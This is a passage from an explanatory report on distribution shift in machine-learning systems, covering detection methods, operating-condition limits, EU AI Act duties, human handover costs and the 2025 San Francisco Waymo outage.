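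Another reply is that alarms should target wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs, because an officer wants to know whether the answer is wrong. Suppose that in the example above the vehicle detector mislabels 6% of the 9,900 familiar inputs and 60% of the 100 unfamiliar ones, for a total of 594 + 60 = 654 errors. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would raise 100 alarms, 40 of them for correct answers, and would miss 594 of the errors. On this view, uncertainty about a photograph with several objects is a good reason for an alarm, even though the photograph is familiar.

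This target also avoids penalising a model for coping with change. OpenOOD includes a harder test in which a blurred photograph of a dog should count as familiar if "dog" is one of the model's classes. Zhang and colleagues found this test a significant challenge for all current approaches. Li and colleagues agree that many users would rather have a model that handles noisy images, or images from another hospital, than one that merely flags them.

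But predicting errors is no easier when conditions change. Predicting them from class probability would miss the dark rock on snow, which is the kind of mistake the army needs to catch. To check such predictions, the army would also need correct answers from the new conditions, which it may not have. If an input belongs to none of the model's classes, every answer is wrong, so detecting that the input is unfamiliar also detects an error.

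### Language models

Unfamiliar inputs are hard even to define for a large language model. Developers train these models on vast collections of text and often don't disclose what is in them. Without that information, an outside user can't measure how far a question is from the training data, or use held-out text known to be familiar to set a threshold. A question may also be new in its wording but ordinary in its content, or combine familiar facts in an unfamiliar way. Detecting likely errors is therefore more practical than detecting unfamiliar inputs.

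Uncertainty scores used with image classifiers don't necessarily work on text. Li and colleagues tested BART, an older language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. BART was right 96.3% of the time on familiar examples. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar examples, detectors using these scores accepted more than 95% of examples from one unfamiliar dataset and more than 92% from another. Rejecting 5% of inputs at random would work about as well. But the first unfamiliar dataset uses the same three labels, so BART may have answered many of its examples correctly, and accepting those would do no harm. The results also may not apply to chatbots, which write their own answers instead of choosing from fixed labels.

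When a model writes free text, the probabilities it assigns to its own tokens (words or parts of words) may help detect an unfamiliar input. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls as the answer gets longer. Ten tokens at 90% each give only 35%. Developers often average the log probabilities to avoid penalising long answers. The average can still be low only because the model could have phrased the same answer in many ways, or high because a false statement is common in the training text.

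Measuring agreement between samples reduces the problem of phrasing. The developer asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and groups the answers by meaning. Suppose an officer asks a planning aid for the range of an enemy missile. If nine out of ten answers give 40 km in different words, agreement is 90%. If four give 40 km, three give 60 km and three give 80 km, agreement is 40%, and the officer has reason to check. But samples from one model can agree on the same mistake, as can copies of a classifier that share a shortcut. If the enemy has introduced a longer-range missile since the model's training ended, all ten answers may give the old figure.

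A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal numbers to predict whether its answer is right:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of internal numbers at some point in the answer, and developers fit the weights w and the constant b to questions with known answers. A probe needs only one answer per question, so it takes much less computation than repeated sampling. But it needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model as an online service usually don't give. It also has its own training distribution. If developers fit a probe to geography questions, it may rely on features that hard geography questions share, and those features may not help with questions about air defences.

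Developers can compare these signals, along with a model's stated confidence, by testing them on questions from the new subject. Suppose a model answers 200 questions about air defences and gets 140 right and 60 wrong. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 8,400 pairs. If the right answer has the higher agreement in 6,300 of them and there are no ties, agreement has an AUROC of 75% for predicting errors on that subject. The test requires someone who knows the correct answers, and a good result on another subject, such as geography, can't replace testing on the new one.

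## Detecting change across a stream of cases or during an episode

If new inputs are only slightly unusual, a score for one input is weak evidence of a shift. Suppose light haze over the desert raises the share of patches that set off the army's out-of-distribution detector from 5% to 10%. A single alarm is then only twice as likely in haze as in clear air. But 1,000 clear patches should produce about 50 alarms, give or take 7, while 1,000 hazy ones should produce about 100, a rise that chance alone would almost never cause.

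The delay in detecting a change depends on how many patches are needed to distinguish it from random variation. The expected excess of alarms grows in proportion to the number of patches, n, and random variation only in proportion to √n. If thicker haze raises the alarm rate to 10%, the excess reaches three standard deviations after about 170 patches. If thinner haze raises the rate only to 6%, this takes about 4,300 patches, because an effect one-fifth as large needs 25 times as many. For a drone that sends 100 patches an hour, the delay is under two hours with the thicker haze and nearly two days with the thinner.

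### Comparing a batch with familiar data

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many ways to run one on images. Tests that compare thousands of pixel values directly tend to lose power, so engineers first reduce each image to a few numbers. The softmax outputs of the existing classifier worked best overall.

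The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then looks at one output at a time and finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Here F(z) is the share of images with an output of at most z. If 70% of familiar desert patches get a target probability of at most one half, but only 55% of new patches do, Z is at least 0.15. With a large familiar sample and m new patches, a gap above about 1.36/√m is significant at the 5% level. This threshold is 0.136 for 100 patches and 0.19 for 50, so a gap of 0.15 is significant only in the larger batch.

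A classifier with ten classes needs ten such tests. If each had a 5% false-alarm rate and they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, giving each test a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. For 100 patches, this raises the gap required for an alarm from 0.136 to about 0.17.

Rabanser and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits and small photographs, which they altered by adding noise, rotating images or removing part of a class, among other changes. The test detected the following shares of the shifts:

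| New images in the batch | All shifts | Small shifts | Medium shifts | Large shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 0% | 14% | 32% |
| 100 | 47% | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 54% | 76% | 100% |

Shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were also hard to find. The test detected 66% of them from 10,000 images. It can miss some shifts completely, because many different images produce the same softmax outputs. If snow hid some vehicles and made an equal number of rocks look like vehicles, the outputs might have the same distribution as before. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that such coincidences are very rare unless an adversary arranges them, and they don't offer the method as a defence against adversaries.

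### Betting that something has changed

A batch test cannot be run until the batch is full, and repeating it causes more false alarms. If nothing changed, a daily test at the 5% level would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days.

Conformal test martingales avoid both problems. They update after every case, and their limit on false alarms covers the whole period of monitoring. Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues (2012), in *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line*, describe the procedure. First, a formula gives each case a strangeness score, such as its distance from the most similar other case. The newest case then gets a p-value from its rank:

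p = (number of cases with a higher score + θ × number with an equal score) / n

Here n counts all the cases so far, including the new one, and θ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. The new case always ties with itself, so if three of 100 patches have higher scores and no other patch ties, p lies between 0.03 and 0.04.

Suppose the cases are exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely, as it is for independent cases from one unchanging distribution. The newest case is then equally likely to have any rank, so its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the p-values are also independent of one another, so earlier ones don't help predict the next.

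The monitor uses these p-values to place bets with imaginary money. It starts with a capital of 1 and, after each case, updates it with a formula such as:

new capital = old capital × 0.5/√p

The factor averages exactly 1 when p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so without a shift the expected capital stays the same. A p-value below 0.25 raises the capital and one above 0.25 lowers it. For example, p = 0.04 multiplies the capital by 2.5, and p = 0.64 multiplies it by 0.625. Six patches in a row at p = 0.04 multiply the capital by 2.5⁶, or about 244.

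A player in a fair game is unlikely ever to become very rich. Ville's inequality makes this precise:

chance that the capital ever reaches C ≤ 1/C

If engineers set the alarm at a capital of 100, the chance that it ever sounds without a shift is at most 1%, however long they run it. In the example, five odd patches bring the capital to 98 and the sixth sets off the alarm. *ICM Ensemble with Novel Betting Functions for Concept Drift* (2024) uses the same threshold to reject exchangeability at the 1% level.

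Fedorova and colleagues tested the method on a US postal dataset of handwritten digits, whose training and test images are known to differ. One martingale reached about 20 billion with the images in their original order, but ended at about 0.01 after the researchers shuffled them.

The simple bet reacts more slowly when a change comes after many ordinary patches. Its average factor is 1, but a typical run loses about 18% of its capital per ordinary patch, because the average depends on rare large wins that offset many small losses. After 100 ordinary patches, the capital might be a few billionths. It would then take about 27 patches at p = 0.04 to reach 100, instead of six without the earlier losses.

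This bet also gains capital only when there are too many small p-values. If fog made every patch look unusually plain, the p-values might gather near 1 and the capital would shrink. Fedorova and colleagues' "plug-in" martingale uses past p-values to estimate which values occur too often, and bets on those. They found this flexibility necessary on a satellite dataset.

A large capital is evidence against exchangeability, but exchangeability can fail even when deployment conditions haven't changed. For example, if the drone hovers over one odd rock, six overlapping frames could set off the alarm, so the army should count each object only once. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) raises a related concern about models that adapt while in use. If such a model also produces the strangeness scores, the scores may not be exchangeable and the false-alarm limit may not apply.

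### Tolerating mild shift

An ordinary martingale can raise an alarm over a change that makes the model's task easier. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical sepsis model. The hospital doesn't need an alarm if more young adults arrive, because their risk is easier to predict and they were common in the training data. It does need one if the patients are much older than those in the training data, or if a new microbe is especially dangerous to children.

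WATCH runs two martingales, the first of which uses only the inputs. When the first grows past a set level, WATCH trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which yields an estimate of how much more common each kind of input has become. The second martingale uses these estimates as weights when ranking new cases. If snow has become more common, earlier snowy patches get more weight, as with reweighted training examples, so a new patch no longer ranks as strange just because it is snowy.

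The weighted martingale scores each case by comparing the model's prediction with the correct answer. If its capital still grows, either the correct answers have changed or the weights don't compensate for the change in inputs. Prinster and colleagues diagnose concept shift if only this martingale raises an alarm, and severe covariate shift if both do. But both martingales would also grow if the two kinds of shift happened together, so alarms from both don't rule out concept shift.

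In one experiment on US medical-spending data, the mix of people changed after 500 of 3,000 cases, but the model's 90% prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. An ordinary martingale raised an alarm and WATCH did not. When the researchers brightened small photographs, WATCH raised no alarm at mild and moderate levels but did at the most severe level.

The table shows how many cases passed between a concept shift and an alarm, for WATCH and for methods that directly track how often the prediction intervals miss the right answer. Under the strict guarantee, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. Under the weaker guarantee, an average of at least 20,000 cases pass before a false alarm.

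| Dataset | WATCH, strict | Tracking misses, strict | WATCH, weaker | Tracking misses, weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

With the strict guarantee, WATCH is more than three times as fast. With the weaker guarantee, its lead is much smaller, and it disappears on the bike data. The version with the weaker guarantee in effect starts a new bet at every case and adds up the results, so a long quiet period doesn't use up nearly all its capital.

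The false-alarm limits assume that the estimated weights are right, so an alarm may mean only that the classifier estimated them badly. Prinster and colleagues also corrected their theory after publication because it omitted an assumption about how new cases depend on earlier ones. They say the correction doesn't affect the experiments.

### Harmful and harmless shift

With enough data, a test will detect differences that have no practical effect. Rabanser and colleagues found a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits long used to test classifiers. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, which did no harm. In another dataset, the original images showed objects from one side and the new images from the other. The test easily detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before.

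To judge whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues train a second classifier to separate familiar images from new ones. They get correct labels for the images it most confidently identifies as new, then check the original model's answers against those labels. They report that this requires labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. But the chosen images are the new ones that differ most from the familiar images, so the model may do worse on them than on new images in general.

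A random sample gives a fairer estimate of overall accuracy, and it needn't be large. If an analyst labels 100 random patches from the north, a detector that is still 94% accurate should get 94 right, give or take two or three. If it gets only 80 right, the army has good evidence that accuracy has fallen.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Correct labels may be slow or expensive to obtain, so engineers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy using only the inputs and the model's outputs. The simplest way is to average the model's confidence. This works only if the model is still calibrated in the new conditions, and the Air Force's target-recognition program apparently was not.

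A better method adjusts for how confident the model was on familiar data. Suppose the vehicle detector is right on 94% of held-out desert patches, and 94% of those patches have a confidence above 65%. If only 80% of the new patches exceed 65%, the method estimates an accuracy of 80%. The confidence values don't need to be calibrated, but the method assumes that confidence relates to accuracy in the same way on new data. The detector calls dark rocks on snow vehicles with 99.97% confidence, so the method would count all of these errors as correct.

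For covariate shift, engineers can reweight the results of the original test. Suppose the detector was right on 95% of bare patches and 60% of snowy ones, and 2% of the test patches were snowy. If 40% are snowy now, the estimate is

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60% = 81%.

This assumes the detector is as accurate as before on each kind of patch, and that the test included enough snow. Only 20 out of 1,000 test patches would be snowy, so the 60% could easily be wrong by 10 points or more. For label shift, engineers can use the detector's alert rate to estimate the new share of targets, and then use that share to calculate the detector's accuracy, as long as its two error rates have not changed.

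Another approach is to train two copies of a model and use how often they disagree as an estimate of the error rate. This depends on the copies making different mistakes. The ResNet-50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet photographs but were wrong on 74%, so their disagreement indicated a problem but greatly underestimated the error rate.

No method of this kind can detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, such as the enemy's switch to local lorries. The model's outputs and any estimate based on them stay the same, so the shift goes undetected until someone inspects the lorries.

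Even with such checks, the army may learn about some errors much later than others. If patrols visit only the objects the detector flags, they will soon discover its false alerts but not the enemy lorries it missed. Sending a few patrols to unflagged objects would correct this. RAND's proposal to measure how quickly cybersecurity data go out of date likewise requires correct labels for the later months.

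### Monitoring a policy during an episode

The successive states of a flight aren't exchangeable even in ordinary conditions, because each depends on the previous state and the policy's action. Detectors for policies therefore usually compare an episode with recordings of ordinary episodes.

Unusual observations may reveal that a drone's camera is tilted, and unusual actions, such as constant hard steering, may reveal that the drone is having trouble flying. But an overloaded drone can be in an ordinary place and receive an ordinary command, and only its response will be wrong. A detector can catch this by monitoring transitions, each of which consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. It learns from ordinary flights to predict the next state, and raises an alarm when its predictions fail.

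Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, argue that two simple statistics are often enough. Their detector takes the last ten values of each observed quantity, such as altitude, and computes the average and a similarity:

similarity = s × exp(−d/σ²)

Here d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest value and the earlier ones, and s and σ are adjustable constants. The similarity is close to s when the altitude is steady and close to zero when it jumps suddenly. For each quantity, an isolation forest, which is a collection of random decision trees, then scores how unusual the pair of statistics is, and the detector averages the scores.

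An earlier method, DEXTER, feeds 794 statistics per quantity into the same kind of forest. Aljaafari and colleagues claim that DEEDEE needs about 600 times less computation and is about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. Training took about 2 seconds for DEEDEE and 20 minutes for DEXTER. The accuracy figures are AUROC values, and averaging the published results by type of change gives a more mixed picture:

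| Change | Tests | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise in the observations | 12 | 80.6% | 85.5% |
| Correlated noise in the dynamics | 12 | 69.7% | 79.1% |
| Altered actions, body mass or outside forces | 20 | 78.9% | 76.1% |

Across all 44 tests, the average gain is 2.6 points. In the third group, a detector called PEDM, which monitors transitions, scored 95% to 99% on four severe changes to a simulated robot arm, while DEEDEE scored 65% to 72%. Each test used one of three simple simulated tasks. DEEDEE's speed is therefore its clearest advantage, and it may be a poor choice where the main risk is a fault in how the machine responds to commands.

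### Errors that rise without a shift

The DEEDEE tests introduce a change partway through an episode and check whether the detector's scores are higher afterwards. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) shows that this kind of test can mislead, because a model's prediction errors often rise late in an episode anyway, for instance when a robot touches the ground. If a drone's landings are hard to predict, a detector will give higher scores towards the end of every flight, and will seem to detect the introduced change even if it had no effect.

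Mittag and colleagues checked this by labelling the later part of ordinary episodes as "changed". Eight of the 15 detectors they tested appeared to find a change, including PEDM and their own detector. They did not test DEEDEE. Its results may also be sound, since the similarly built DEXTER was not among the eight, but nobody has shown this.

Their solution is to run a matching ordinary episode and compare scores at the same time step. For a flight with a fault, they compare step 300 only with step 300 of the matching flight without one. In earlier work by the same team, this correction cut one detector's AUROC from 90% to 54%, which is barely better than guessing.

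Their own detector rests on an idea from physics about whether a process looks the same in reverse. One model estimates the probability of the next state given the current state and action, and another estimates the probability of the current state given the next state and action. The raw score is

log P(next state | current state, action) − log P(current state | next state, action).

The detector measures how many standard deviations this lies from its normal value at that time step, and averages the last 20 results. Across six simulated environments, it had an average AUROC of 95.8%, compared with 91.7% for PEDM, and ran about 100 times faster.

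The reversal did not help, though. A version with only the forward model had a statistically indistinguishable AUROC and raised alarms about two steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend that version. Allowing for the normal value at each time step and averaging over several steps did help. Including the action helped by only 1 percentage point, although a preliminary test without matched episodes had suggested 9 points.

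The detector's average delay was about 11 steps, or a fifth of a second for a drone that receives 50 commands a second. But at the same threshold, it also raised alarms on 5% of steps in ordinary episodes, which for the drone means 2.5 false alarms a second on average. An operator would need a stricter threshold and have to accept a longer delay. The main results cover four kinds of sudden change, all in simulation. When observations arrived late, the AUROC was only about 68% in the two environments where the team could test this, because a slightly old observation still looks normal.

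### Using a shift detector in training

Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, uses a shift detector to train the model instead of to monitor it. The aim is to find features that stay stable when conditions change and so avoid shortcuts. Developers usually shuffle their training examples, but this method keeps them in the order in which people collected them. Training then minimises

average prediction loss + λ × average capital of a conformal martingale,

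where the martingale examines the model's features and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the features change partway through the sequence, the capital grows. Training therefore favours features that hide the change but still predict the answer. Ranks move in jumps, which gradient-based training can't use, so Majumdar replaces them with smooth approximations.

Suppose the army photographed vehicles first on sand and later on gravel, where their tracks are fainter. A feature that responds to tyre marks would differ between the two halves of the data, but one that responds to the vehicle's shape would not. To find changes like this, the method runs a separate martingale for each label, so that it compares targets only with other targets.

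Majumdar tested the idea by training classifiers to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, with the digits coloured red or green. 25% of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a classifier that ignored colour could score at most 75%. Colour matched the label 90% of the time in the first half of the training data, 60% in the second half and 10% in the test. An ordinary network relied on colour and failed. The new method did about as well as an older technique that requires developers to specify when the change happened. The new method also helped a simulated robot place a block in a bowl when the colours of the bowl and table were new.

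None of this guarantees good performance in deployment. The robot's training scenes varied in blue and green but not in red, so a feature that reacts to red could have passed the detector and then failed at a red table. Photographs from one summer likewise give the method no information about snow. A feature may also pass the developers' detector when a stronger one would have caught it. Sometimes every useful feature reveals the change. If targets become rarer while the army is collecting data, any feature that identifies targets will reflect that, unless the method compares targets only with targets.

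The method can also weaken later monitoring. In the robot experiment, the martingale rose quickly on the raw images but stayed low on the trained features, as Majumdar intended. Engineers who monitor only the trained features could miss a real change in conditions, so they should also monitor the raw inputs.

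## What to do when a system may be outside its range

An alarm from a shift detector helps only if someone has already decided how to respond to it. If the alarm sounds while a drone is flying over snow, the operator may have only seconds to act, which is too little time to find out whether the tests included snow or who should take over.

### Writing down the operating conditions

Engineers can settle much of this before deployment by listing the conditions in which they have tested a system and in which people may use it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, published detailed guidance on this in 2024. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* covers systems that assist pilots and other staff or work in a team with them. EASA calls the list of conditions the "operational design domain". Under the guidance, developers should define it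 as a set of parameters with ranges, show that their data cover those ranges, and have the finished system monitor whether its inputs stay inside them.

For the army's vehicle detector, part of the list might look like this:

| Condition | Tested range | Check during use |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Sand and gravel, no snow | Weather report and out-of-distribution detector |
| Height of the sun | 20° to 70° | Calculation from time and position |
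| Height of the camera | 300 to 1,000 m | Altimeter |
| Share of objects that are targets | 10% to 30% | Alert rate over the last 1,000 objects |
| Meaning of "target" | Military vehicles only | Weekly review by intelligence staff |

At its usual error rates, the detector flags 13.5% to 30.5% of objects when 10% to 30% of them are targets. On the quiet border it would flag about 6%, so checking the alert rate would catch a shift that isn't visible in any single image. EASA likewise asks developers to monitor the distribution of the inputs as well as their range. People must do the last check because no instrument can detect whether the enemy has started to use local lorries.

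If a system does well in the middle of each range, that is only weak evidence of how it will perform at the edges. EASA distinguishes edge cases, in which one parameter has a rare value, from corner cases, in which at least two do. A very low sun is an edge case, and a very low sun seen from the maximum height is a corner case. Combined changes can do much more harm than their separate effects suggest, as seemed to happen with the robot policy π0.5. But ten conditions with three levels each give 59,049 combinations, so engineers can test only some of them.

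The list can also omit a condition that matters, such as whether the traffic lights are working. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19144* describes the conditions that the robotaxi company Waymo proposed in 2022. Its cars would drive in San Francisco and part of a neighbouring county, on roads with speed limits up to 65 miles per hour, by day or night, in weather that included rain and fog. An evening when the traffic lights lose power meets all of those conditions.

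Regulators and developers may later have to narrow the conditions in which a system is allowed to operate. According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide and recalled its software because of problems with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections.

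### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some of this good practice compulsory for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The duties that bear most directly on distribution shift are:

| Subject | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and declare the accuracy in the instructions |
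| Instructions (Article 13) | Describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life |

The Act sets no minimum percentage for accuracy, so the duty to describe circumstances that affect accuracy may matter more. Under that duty, a provider who quotes "94% accurate" would also have to mention snow if snow could foreseeably reduce that accuracy.

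These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not bind the developers of the army's planning aid.

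### When to hand over

A system that abstains declines to act on its own answer and hands the case to someone or something else. Suppose a wrong action costs 100, a right one costs nothing and a handover costs 5. If the chance of error is p, acting costs 100p on average, so the system should hand over when

100p > 5, or p > 5%.

The 5% threshold assumes that the person who takes over is never wrong. If that person is wrong with probability h, a handover costs 5 + 100h on average, and the threshold rises to 5% + h. For example, if the person is wrong 4% of the time, the system should hand over only when its own chance of error exceeds 9%.

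The rule also works only if p is correct. Suppose the system reports a 3% chance of error on a snowy patch, but the true figure is 20%. Under the rule, the system acts because 3 is less than 5. The real average cost is 20, so 1,000 such cases would cost 20,000 instead of the 5,000 for handing them over. A stricter threshold of 2% would catch these cases, but it would also hand over every familiar patch on which the 3% is correct, because no threshold can separate two groups with the same reported chance of error.

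An out-of-distribution detector can help by flagging cases that seem unlike the training data so that people can review them. Suppose each error costs 100 and each review costs 5. Of 1,000 cases, 900 are familiar, with a true error rate of 3%, and 100 are unfamiliar, with a true error rate of 20%. Acting on every recommendation without review costs 4,700. If the detector flags 60% of the unfamiliar cases and 5% of the familiar ones, and people handle the flagged cases correctly, the total falls to 3,890. But if fewer than about 1.1% of cases are unfamiliar, the detector adds more in review costs than it saves in errors.

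### Choosing a fallback

The quickest fallback is usually a simpler rule that engineers have verified. If the drone flies into wind unfamiliar to its policy, a conventional autopilot could fly it home at a fixed height. Engineers can analyse such a rule much more thoroughly than a neural network. But the rule also works only under certain conditions, and an autopilot that needs satellite navigation can't guide the drone home when the enemy jams the signal.

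A system can stop safely only if it can reach a state in which doing nothing is harmless. A robot arm can usually freeze. A drone can land, though perhaps on enemy ground, but an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air. A planning aid can withhold its recommendation, but this is safe only if the staff have time to plan without it.

People can deal with the widest range of surprises, but they are slow, they need information and practice, and there have to be enough of them. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that repeated deference to AI may erode people's ability to make complex assessments themselves. Staff who plan by hand only when the aid fails will be out of practice when it does.

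### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can cross, and waits for the answer. The design combines all three fallbacks: a simple rule, a stop and a human decision.

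Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) dates the spike to about 5 pm, five hours after the first signals failed. Some cars stood at intersections while they waited, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

On an ordinary day, cars need help at unrelated times, so a small team can serve a large fleet. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). If each request took a minute to answer, they could handle about 70 a minute. The wait would be short at 60 requests a minute, but at 100 the queue would grow by 30 a minute, and after 20 minutes a newly stopped car would wait more than eight minutes. Distribution shift makes such surges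 likely because it can affect every copy of a system at once.

Under the cost rule, if waiting in the queue raises the cost of a handover from 5 to 25, the threshold also rises, from 5% to 25%. A 25% chance of error is unacceptable when crossing an intersection, because a wrong crossing can kill someone and should be assigned a cost far above 100. It is better to keep the queue short or take the cars off the road before it forms.

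Published accounts of the outage differ on the numbers. In its filing, Waymo reported 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, among 829 vehicles. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which can't be right if only 829 were there. Waymo's explanation, reported by the local news site The Voice of San Francisco, is that some vehicles stopped more than once. The average was about 1.9 stops per vehicle.

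Waymo says that over 96% of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on by itself, which is consistent with SFCTA's count of at least 63 manual retrievals, or just under 4%. Nobody can calculate how often cars got stuck at dark lights, because the stops include ordinary traffic jams. Even if every stop had happened at a dark light, the total would be less than a quarter of the crossings.

Waymo's filing mentions no notable issues in the early afternoon, but the head of the city's emergency department told a hearing that problems with the cars began almost immediately. Her staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes. Stopping was not always safe for other people. SFCTA reports that stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

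Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis also blocked one another. Assistants who handle each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam, because one car may have to move before the next can.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, a simple way to monitor for shift across the fleet. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there send fewer requests. This shortens the queue, but the cars then rely more on the four-way-stop rule, so safety depends on how well they apply it. Outsiders can't check whether the staffing is now sufficient. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of seven companies, including Waymo, told Senator Markey how often remote assistants intervene.

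### Adapting the system

Engineers can also try to adapt the system to the new conditions. Zhao (2026), in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, tested this on a simulated two-legged walker whose controller plans from camera images. Zhao made its torso three or five times as heavy. A detector fitted to ordinary episodes identified the change almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 99%, and also worked for torso weights that Zhao had not used to set it up.

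Correcting the walk was much harder. Retraining the controller cut its score under ordinary conditions by 20 points in one set of tests and 50 in another. Applying one learned correction everywhere cut it by 410 points. Zhao's method leaves the controller unchanged and adds a correction, trained for one kind of shift, only when the detector identifies that shift. This raised the heavy walker's score by 5 to 8 points without a clear loss under ordinary conditions.

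The gain is statistically solid but tiny. The heavy walker started at about 26 points, while the same controller scored about 975 when Zhao only doubled the damping in the walker's joints. With weakened motors, a correction trained for that fault lowered the score by 17 points, though this could be chance. Zhao suggests that the method works only when the shift makes the controller fail in a consistent way. All these results come from simulation.

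Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, had more success with faulty sensors, also only in simulation. They train several networks with memory, each of which receives a different random subset of the sensor readings. Each network proposes an action and a variance, which is larger when the network is less sure. The controller combines the proposals, giving more weight to the confident ones, and after every step it trains each network towards the combined action. The weight of that training is

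1 − k², where k = combined variance / (combined variance + network's variance).

Less certain networks learn more because they get larger weights. For example, when the combined variance is 1, a network with a variance of 4 gets a weight of 0.96, while one with a variance of 0.25 gets 0.36.

When Lemmel and colleagues shifted one joint reading on a simulated four-legged robot, the robot could no longer walk. Controllers whose networks each received 50% or 70% of the readings recovered to nearly their original performance over 100 episodes of further training. Those whose networks received every reading did not recover, and no controller recovered without the further training. Recovery was only partial after a sensor failed completely.

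The method suits a single fault. If five networks each receive a random half of the readings, the chance that all five receive the faulty one is about 3%. With two faulty readings, the chance that every network receives at least one is 24%. With ten, nearly every network would be affected, and they might train one another towards a shared mistake. Snow is more like the last case because it changes most of a camera image. Lemmel and colleagues have not tested the method with several simultaneous faults or on a physical robot.

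Danesh and colleagues adapt the policy before deployment by widening domain randomisation until their value estimates agree. They tested this on a physical four-legged robot, using ten recorded runs of a safe default policy to check for agreement. A new policy trained with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the body failed the check. It passed after they widened the range to 3 kg and trained it further. The robot then completed 60-second trials on concrete, carpet and terrazzo, including tests with a 3 kg load, without a failure.

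In these trials, a policy that passed the check could walk. The trials don't show whether the rejected policy would have failed, and testing it could damage the robot. In simulation, Danesh and colleagues found that policies with more disagreement earned less reward. The method needs recordings that represent the target setting, which an army may not have for enemy territory. It also varies only one property at a time.

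Every adaptation produces a system that the original tests did not cover. A controller that updates 50 times a second goes through 3,000 versions a minute, too many to test. Engineers can limit the damage by keeping the last tested version and returning to it if performance drops. The AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

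### What a recommendation should carry

An officer can't retrain a planning aid in the middle of an operation, but can often judge whether its advice applies if the necessary facts come with it. The recommendation to send the drone against the missile launcher could look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Advice | Use the drone with the laser-guided missile only if the sky is clear |
| Tested conditions | 36 hits in 40 trials, in summer, over open desert, under a clear sky |
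| How this case differs | Low cloud now; no trials under cloud |
| Sources | Launcher: drone image from 05:40, labelled by software, not yet checked by an analyst. Weather: station report from 06:00 |

The number of trials matters because 36 hits in 40 trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 76% to 97%. Developers can list the tested conditions in advance, but software has to compare that list with current data to identify any differences.

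Sources and dates would also help with errors unrelated to test conditions. A note that a chatbot had identified the Chinese ship's cargo might have prompted an earlier check. For the school in Minab, reviewers would have learned more from the date an analyst last confirmed the site's use than from a confidence score.

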